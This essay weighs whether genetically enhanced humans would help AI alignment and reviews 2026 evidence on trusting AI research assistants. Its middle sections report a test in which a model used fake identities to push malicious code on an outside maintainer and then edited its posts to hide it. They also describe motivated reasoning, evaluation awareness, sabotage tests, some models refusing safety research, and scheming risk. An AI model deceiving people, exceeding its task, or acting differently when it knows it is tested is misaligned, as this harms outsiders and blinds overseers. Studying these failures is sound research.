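The most serious worry in part 2 is that enhanced people would speed up AI capabilities more than safety. Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research into scaling up promising methods ("Red" work) and looking for new ideas ("Blue" work). Red work needs huge data centres and attracts people with money and status, while Blue work needs difficult ideas and little equipment, so Blue work would gain most directly from greater intelligence. Regulation would gain much less, because it depends on patient explanation and negotiation among people who are mostly not enhanced.

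He also argues that adding many fairly clever people would help capabilities research a great deal, while alignment would mostly need a few extraordinary ones. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel, see what works and combine the results. Alignment researchers often have to understand one constraint before they can look for the next, and they need patience and humility as well as technical skill.

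Enhancement wouldn't help even if it sped up alignment and capabilities research equally. Suppose capabilities researchers are 20 years from superhuman AI and alignment researchers are 40 years from a solution. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, superhuman AI arrives in 10 years and the alignment solution in 20, so the disaster still happens, but sooner. For both to arrive at the same time, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research twice as much as capabilities research.

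A halt seems to answer this objection because it stops one side of the race, but a halt that covered only large training runs would leave the objection largely unanswered. Enhanced people would accelerate Blue work more than any other research, and, as Carlsmith warned, a halt is harder to enforce on ideas than on chips.

Benson-Tilsen replies in part 1 that if society leads so many gifted people into dangerous research, it should fix that, and that fixing it may itself take more intelligence. That is fair as a long-term aim, but the first enhanced generation would have to choose careers before it could reform the incentives that shape those choices. A better reply is that the harm can't come earlier than the benefit, because children don't speed up either field. If superhuman AI comes before they grow up, enhancement will have made little difference either way. The objection is strongest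 if AI progress is slow and nobody restrains it.

### Power and who gets enhanced

In part 2, Benson-Tilsen worries that an early group of enhanced people might form a close community, share the same errors and persuade everyone else to trust them too much. He also worries that raising IQ might make people more capable but no wiser, like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. In part 1 he had argued that wisdom is partly a difficult cognitive skill, so greater intelligence should help with it. But Newton pursued alchemy despite his intelligence, so that help may not be reliable.

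The fear of an enhanced ruling class is older than the alignment argument. In 2010 the bioethicist Nicholas Agar warned that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's and would threaten human autonomy even if they meant well. Hughes replies in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) that this is a weak case against gradual, democratic enhancement and a strong one against building alien machine minds. Hughes was one of the four writers Agar criticised, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the comparison is reasonable because enhanced people, unlike machine minds, can't quickly make a million copies of themselves.

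Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the danger of a power grab but think it is manageable if the people involved start out "visibly altruistic", their intelligence rises slowly and they work in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, since restricting it to the morally good would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. With genetic methods, nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. An institution could choose trustworthy adults for its alignment project about two decades later, but it would have no control over how the rest of the enhanced generation used their abilities.

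## When AI assistants cannot be trusted: the UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

Enhanced people would be valuable alignment researchers if AI could do the work but couldn't be trusted. One of the best-documented reasons for distrust is a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people in order to finish a task.

### What happened in the test

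The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks to see whether they could break in and find a protected piece of data. The testers had connected the networks to the open internet so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution.

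In the worst run, after permitted approaches failed, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and an outside developer who had safely examined it warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 was still arguing its case when its computing allowance ran out, as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts.

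UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them and Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

UK AISI accepts that its test design partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have flagged it immediately. But the test conditions explain how Mythos 5 was able to do this better than they explain why it did. An employee who is given an impossible assignment and finds a door unlocked still isn't supposed to defraud a stranger. In some runs, Mythos 5 overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

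### What the replays found

On 23 October UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) alongside a longer technical study, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. Both organisations replayed the worst run by restoring the model to an earlier point, changing some of the information it was given and letting it continue with a simulated internet.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they added all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. This result makes a true rate much below 90% unlikely, but 25 replays are too few to show that the model would always continue.

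The researchers also put direct questions to copies of the model at the same point. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So it could give the right answer when asked and do the opposite when working. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. (Such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, and this one sat in the model's summary of its own earlier work.)

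Bot Mutiny reports that in replays Anthropic started before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when Anthropic had edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. In replays that started with the attack under way, it stopped by itself 2% of the time, and 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" explains this. The two investigations used different methods, but their results are consistent. A warning made a large difference before the attack began and almost none once it was under way. This is a bad property in an automated researcher, which might spend days acting on a choice it made in the first hour.

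Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued poorly that the person was simulated. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character, though many human programmers use them. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas ordinary mistakes would have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers think training may have rewarded models for believing whatever helped them finish a task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

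If the same habit extended to alignment research, an AI asked to show that a safety method worked might find reasons to believe it did. The study covered only cybersecurity challenges, and nobody has shown that the habit extends that far.

Mythos 5 deceived outsiders to complete the task its testers had set, and the investigators found no sign of a hidden goal of its own, so the incident isn't evidence of scheming either. Tests aimed more directly at sabotage have been fairly reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although some of the models often refused to help with it. In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage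 already under way about twice as often as an older model. The institute couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

### The better behaviour of newer models

To test whether the July behaviour was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models through them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the written reasoning of any that held back to see why.

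| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
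| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models have improved dramatically. Mythos 5.1, released less than three months after METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5, attempted an attack once in 300 runs. Anthropic's own replays also show improvement, with newer models beginning the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. GPT-5.5's score is less comforting than it looks, because a model deterred mainly by obstacles may go ahead when there are fewer of them. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

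The newer Anthropic models were also much better at noticing that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from recognising tests. The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

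If the improvement is real, ordinary training can fix this kind of failure within months, and a hedge that takes decades adds little protection against it. If the models only seem better because they recognise tests, developers are losing the ability to tell whether their models are trustworthy.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

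In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the overall conclusion was right. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing.

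A safety case that rests on a model's weakness holds only until models become more capable. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Also in November, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results people can verify.

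The plan to automate alignment research needs an AI that matches top human experts. By the time one exists, METR's main reason for reassurance will be gone. Developers would then need good evidence about the AI's motives, which METR found lacking. UK AISI has since reported that recent models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Degrees of trust

"Too untrustworthy to use" can describe quite different situations, depending on how much work developers are still willing to hand over:

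- **Use for all work.** Developers accept the AI's research even where they can't check it, such as its opinion on whether a safety argument is sound.
- **Use only for work that can be checked.** They accept results that a proof, a test or a repeated experiment can confirm, and people do the rest.
- **No use.** They keep the AI away from alignment research altogether, perhaps because they fear what it might do to their systems while it works.

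The evidence from 2026 supports using AI assistants in alignment research as long as their work is checked. A model that rationalizes convenient conclusions shouldn't be the final judge of a safety argument, but researchers can still use any of its results that can be independently verified.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of work that people can use without trusting its author. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small, well-understood program can check every step, so a valid proof from a scheming AI is as good as one from an honest mathematician. Experiments offer weaker protection, but researchers can still test a proposed safety method on new models that the AI has never seen.

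Checking has limits, though. A proof establishes only the theorem as written, and people still have to decide whether a formal definition of "honest" matches what they mean by the word. An AI working inside a company can also do damage that never shows in its answers. Anthropic gives the example of a model tampering with the results of AI safety research.

If researchers use AI only for work that people can check, how much it speeds up alignment research depends on how much of that research is checkable. Suppose the research would take humans 20 years, and AI does any work it is given ten times as fast. If *c* is the share of the work that people can check, the research takes 20 × [(1 − *c*) + *c*/10] years.

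| Policy | Share that people can check | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Use for all work | Any | 2 |
| Checked use only | 90% | 3.8 |
| Checked use only | 60% | 9.2 |
| Checked use only | 20% | 16.4 |
| No use | Any | 20 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a complete loss of AI help is probably unlikely. If 60% of the work were checkable, developers who distrusted their AI assistants would still finish in less than half the time that unaided people need. An enhanced child born when the work began would be nine when they finished.

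Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that ordinary people can ever finish the part of the work where AI output can't be checked. If they're right, using AI only where its output can be checked leaves the work that might require enhanced people. Even if they're wrong, distrust mostly removes AI from conceptual research, so enhanced people would have much the same job as if the AI were honest but bad at philosophy, or made honest errors that nobody caught.

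### Would developers stop using an AI they distrust?

Organisations acted on their distrust of AI models in the summer of 2026. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, a week before it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests by an outside contractor.

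A developer also has a selfish reason to stop using a suspect AI for alignment work. Sabotaged safety research is worse than useless to the developer relying on it, which would be the first to run the badly aligned successor. A developer that caught an AI corrupting such research would presumably stop using it for that work.

But those pauses were narrow, and Anthropic kept releasing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents, and also introduced a more capable model. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Claude's 26% share of leadership in Anthropic's AI research was the figure for August, the month after the incident. Anthropic distrusted particular behaviour in a particular model, and part of its remedy was a newer model.

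A model's good behaviour can lead developers to take larger risks. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk to date. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whom climbers hire for more dangerous routes.

None of this shows that Anthropic would keep using an AI it had caught scheming. METR agreed that the current risk was low, so carrying on was defensible. The July conduct may also have been rare. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found four incidents it already knew about, but no others of similar or greater severity. But the next warning may be just as ambiguous. Two investigations took almost three months and still couldn't establish the cause of the July incident. A company under competitive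 pressure will find it easy to treat ambiguous evidence as a sign of a defect to fix in the next version.

I think the most likely response to serious distrust is therefore checked use, which is a poor outcome for enhancement. Test scores can confirm much of capabilities research, so a company could stop trusting its AI on the conceptual half of alignment and still let it build more capable systems at full speed. In the example above, alignment would take 9.2 years instead of 2, but superhuman AI would arrive no later.

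Distrust of AI assistants gives human enhancement time to work only if developers respond by also halting capabilities research, and keep it halted for decades. A halt by one company wouldn't be enough, because its rivals would continue. Stopping them all for that long would almost certainly require legal limits on AI.

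## When AI is weak at conceptual work: tests of AI as an alignment researcher

An AI can be honest and still be a poor alignment researcher. In 2026 tests, AI systems were very good at fixing alignment failures when a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked, but little better than chance at choosing between research proposals. If that weakness lasts, people will still make some of the most important decisions in alignment research, and smarter people might make them better.

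### Fixing failures that a benchmark can measure

Chen and colleagues had teams of AI agents repair small open models, one kind of failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination, which here meant making claims that a supplied document doesn't support. Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and started from a survey of earlier research that four other agents had written. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. The five shared what they learned and worked for up to 48 hours.

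A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* shares), which is zero if at least one benchmark doesn't improve. They also threw out any method that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

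The agents' top-ranked methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

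That comparison unfairly favors the AI, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were presumably lucky. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can search through many promising methods cheaply, and they expect people to refine what the agents find.

They also started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, which is a bad sign for the hope that enhanced people would speed up work on this sort of problem.

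In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is encouraging because the plan to automate alignment research depends on weaker AIs aligning stronger ones, but the audit covered only the same ten failures.

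All of this needs good benchmarks. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so someone first has to find several sound ways to measure a failure. Failures that first appear in more capable models may have no benchmark. Other failures may show up only after an AI has worked by itself for days, so each trial would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

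### Choosing between research proposals

An alignment researcher also has to decide which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test hadn't thought of. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

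Researchers outside that discussion scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance, and no other model did measurably better than guessing.

The human score of 77% describes how well people do on the clearest cases. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to a coin toss. Agreement reached 68% only after discussion and only where a researcher felt strongly confident, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

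Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the models, unlike the researchers, had no chance to discuss the proposals. The reply was that models can think for longer instead, which improved Fable 5's result from 48% to 60%, but that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, so the test compares fairly quick impressions.

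One of the models' weaknesses looks fixable. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. That is worse than guessing, so the model was probably making a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues found that models gave proposals too much credit for answering their question, although the instructions warned against this. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A habit like that may be much easier to train away than a general lack of judgement, but a low score alone isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

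### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people won't always catch the mistakes that result from poor judgement. They consider a research programme that seems to succeed and in which no AI sabotages the research. At each step, AI agents and human researchers estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that model, which then helps to assess its successor.

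Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if nobody can say exactly what counts as success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what a bus looks like, but everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically flawed, because asking more people may repeat the same mistake.

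Deciding whether a future AI is safe involves such a task. Developers can't release the AI somewhere it could do serious harm and count how often it misbehaves. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about how the AI would behave there. They also can't rely on a later experiment to correct a wrong judgement, because the first evidence of the mistake might be a catastrophe.

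Training on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in 1,000 papers, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. Developers then train the AI on those verdicts, and each kind of error falls in proportion to how often reviewers caught it, leaving 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 9 errors and miss 41. The AI seems more than five times as reliable, but the number of missed errors has fallen by less than a fifth. These numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that reviewers find one kind of error more easily than another.

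A hint of the same pattern appears outside alignment in *IdeaTaste* (2026), which covers more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals in fields such as code generation. In blind review, the AI proposals came closest to recent human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the AI probably had not found good opportunities that people overlooked.

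Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, which produces far more papers and makes stranger mistakes. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", alerting the model it is testing, which a human colleague would be unlikely to do. Eventually an AI might offer alignment arguments that no human can follow. The case rests mostly on reasoning like this, and much less on counts of undetected errors in AI and human papers.

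### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Even if every paper is correct, people can draw the wrong conclusion from them together. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new AI is scheming, and automated researchers write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the developer can multiply these 2-to-1 ratios, which gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of "not scheming". The chance that the AI is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

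Suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption, such as a mistaken theory of how an AI's personality forms. If they do, a scheming AI would produce the same ten favourable results as an honest one, so the results would be no evidence that the AI is honest.

Take 2,000 equally likely cases, half of them with a scheming AI, and for simplicity let an AI that isn't scheming always produce favourable results. All 1,000 non-scheming cases then yield ten favourable papers. The 200 scheming cases in which the assumption is false do too. In the other 800, the AI has a 50% chance of getting past each paper, and on average fewer than one case gets past all ten. About 201 of the 1,201 cases that look safe, or 17%, therefore involve a scheming AI.

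| Papers | Chance that a shared assumption is false | Combined strength | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 2% | 48 to 1 | 2% |

More papers of the same kind barely help, because the combined strength can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false. Reducing that chance from 20% to 2% helps far more than adding 990 papers.

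The 17% depends on what would happen if the assumption were false. If the results would then be random, ten favourable ones in a row would be very unlikely, so the run itself would be good evidence that the assumption was true, and the chance of scheming would drop back to about 0.1%. The worrying assumptions are therefore the ones whose failure would make every result look safe.

Automated researchers seem likely to share assumptions, since copies of one model have the same training. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one basic technique, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used another. This was partly because the agents read the same survey and could see one another's results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the agents produced them. In the audit, the new method worked much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

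Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods of breaking a hard question into parts would solve the problem, because someone still has to put the parts back together and estimate how much their errors overlap.

### Tests of AI at philosophical argument

Philosophers have settled few of their big questions, but they can often agree on whether an argument is good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to test AI. The test gives a model a short text defending a position and a critique of it, then compares the model's rating of the critique with experts' ratings.

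One text contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because a report of what someone believes is factual, whatever the belief is about. The second premise is the suspicious one, since anyone who calls all of Dahlia's beliefs true is endorsing her moral opinions. Three experts rated the objection's strength between 0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. This was one of the model's largest mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues considered it fairly typical of how models failed, because it reached the wrong answer after little reasoning.

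Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests. The first is a larger version of the test above, with 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. The second checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself.

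The leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. Guessing would score 0, and the best possible score is about 91 because experts' ratings are noisy. For the critiques alone, Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible correlation with the experts' average rating is about 0.85. Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no apparent slowdown. In decision theory, where the questions have definite answers, Fable 5 gets 98% right.

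AI did much better on this test than on TASTE, where guessing could have matched Opus 5's score. Judging whether an argument succeeds may be easier than judging whether a research project will, because the project's success depends on facts that nobody has yet. Both tests treat expert opinion as the correct answer. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so a model could do well partly by learning Cooper's opinions. However, other experts who rated the same critiques agreed with Cooper much more than models did.

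### Does success in mathematics carry over?

AI's record in mathematics is the best reason to expect that its weakness at conceptual work won't last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult math problems. Another OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a Lean proof, which came via Claude in November, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

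To get results like these, a mathematician has to choose among many approaches, most of which lead nowhere, and often has to invent the right definition before a proof is possible. That looks a lot like research taste, and anyone who predicted a few years ago that AI would lack the judgement for original mathematics was badly wrong.

But an AI that can check its answers needs much less judgement. If 1 in 100 of its ideas is right, a proof checker lets it find a right one in about 100 attempts on average, which may take an afternoon. Without the checker, it has no reliable way to tell that idea from the 99 wrong ones. An evaluation by METR in early 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote, found that agents were "exceptionally strong" where progress was easy to verify, but had significantly worse judgement than human experts.

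GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, may show how large the gap between the two abilities can be. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression after reading other users' reactions, but it fits the pattern METR found.

Cooper and colleagues, however, found that models with greater general ability also tended to rate philosophical arguments better. So progress on checkable problems probably carries over to evaluating arguments, but there is little sign so far that it carries over to choosing what to work on. Mathematics also helps alignment directly wherever researchers can turn a question into a theorem, which leaves less conceptual work to do.

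### Wei Dai on philosophical competence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, thinks AI's weakness at philosophy may have a deeper cause than a shortage of benchmarks. Scientists make predictions and drop the theories that fail, which explains fairly well why science works. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes philosophical reasoning good, the subject of metaphilosophy. Developers therefore don't know what to train an AI to do in philosophy, and might not notice if it only learned to sound wise. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to automate science and engineering than philosophy. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from June 2026, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of the best AIs must lag dangerously behind their capabilities.

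If it does lag, alignment research will have to wait for people to solve its philosophical parts. People might also use powerful, perfectly obedient AI to act on a bad moral theory. Dai sees a pause as a way to gain time to improve human intelligence and philosophy, which would help with both problems.

How much this weakness matters depends on how much philosophy alignment requires. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith accepts that alignment may require a lot of conceptual research. He rejects the stronger claim that developers must build AIs they would trust to rule the universe, whose values would have to be exactly right. An AI that is only a good assistant could also be useful without much philosophical judgement, by working out what each position implies and leaving the choice to people.

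The results on the Conceptual Reasoning Index count somewhat against Dai. Models have come steadily closer to expert ratings of philosophical arguments even though nobody has solved metaphilosophy. Human students also learn to do philosophy without solving it. Dai's worry is more convincing for questions that today's experts can't judge, because an AI would have no expert ratings to learn from.

### What enhanced people would add

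Enhanced people would lack the same feedback that AI lacks, because nobody, however intelligent, can run an experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

The discussions recorded for TASTE give a rough idea of how much it might help to have more able researchers. Baig and colleagues sorted the researchers' disagreements by cause. About 37% came from misreading a proposal, unclear writing, uncertainty over how fully a proposal had to answer its question, or not knowing about earlier work. More able readers would make fewer of these mistakes, but so would ordinary readers who had more than ten minutes. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. A very able researcher might predict those facts better, though an experiment would settle them more reliably. In a further 21%, the researchers gave different weights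 to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and it isn't clear that greater intelligence would make them agree.

Brilliant people have worked on philosophy for more than two thousand years and resolved few of its largest debates, though they have produced arguments that both sides recognise as important. Enhanced people would probably add better arguments, but it would be optimistic to expect certainty from them.

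Better arguments could still be very valuable. In the example of the ten papers, the most useful contribution is to notice the shared assumption and find a way to test it, which can take just one good idea. People are also less likely to share an AI's blind spots than another copy of that AI is. Unenhanced people have this advantage too, so enhancement adds only the benefits of greater ability.

Better reviewers would also improve the AI's training. In the earlier example, reviewers caught a tenth of the subtle errors, and 41 errors got through after training. If enhanced reviewers caught half of them, and developers trained the AI on their verdicts, 13 errors would get through. No one knows whether seven extra standard deviations of IQ would have that effect. The few enhanced reviewers would also have an enormous number of papers to review.

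Some improvement in human judgement is available much sooner than enhancement. After discussion, the TASTE researchers who felt strongly confident agreed with outsiders 68% of the time, compared with 59% or less under every other condition. Knowing which judgements to rely on is useful, and it took unenhanced people about an hour of discussion for every five questions. Funders could pay for more careful versions, with longer reviews by specialists, while enhancement is still in the laboratory.

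### How long the weakness is likely to last

Judging by the existing tests, AI may not stay weak at conceptual work for long. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on rating critiques in about August 2027, before a child conceived in December 2026 would be born. Models may take longer to get good at choosing between research proposals, since the best one only narrowly beat chance. But the TASTE team thinks future models could close the gap, and correcting the bias towards the question might close part of it quickly.

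Reaching the ceiling would mean that an AI rates arguments about as well as the experts who first rated them. Tests that use human ratings as the correct answers can't show whether an AI has surpassed those experts. Guests on a Forethought podcast discussed whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own level. Enhanced people could evaluate more advanced work, which is perhaps their most distinctive contribution in this world. They would be needed if alignment required conceptual work better than any present expert's, and if AI either couldn't do it or couldn't convince anyone that it had.

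Governments would probably have to stop AI from improving for enhanced people to arrive while the shortage still matters. Otherwise, long before any enhanced child grew up, either AI would learn to do conceptual work too, or somebody would very probably build superhuman AI without that work. A halt in August 2026 would have left AI able to reduce measurable failures cheaply but little better than chance at choosing research proposals. People would then have decades of conceptual work to do, with AI helping on the rest, and enhanced people could arrive in time to join them.

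## When AI is restricted and biotechnology is not: draft treaties and bills

Genetic enhancement needs decades, and only a lasting halt on AI would reliably provide them. MIRI's governance team has written the most detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which includes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI, the treaty has fifteen articles and the full report is more than fifty pages long. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet. Three proposals in the US Congress are closer to becoming law but would restrict much less.

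### What the draft agreement would stop

The agreement limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval in advance, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
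| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, were each trained with roughly four or five times as much computation as the upper limit allows. People could keep using models like these, but nobody could train another at that scale.

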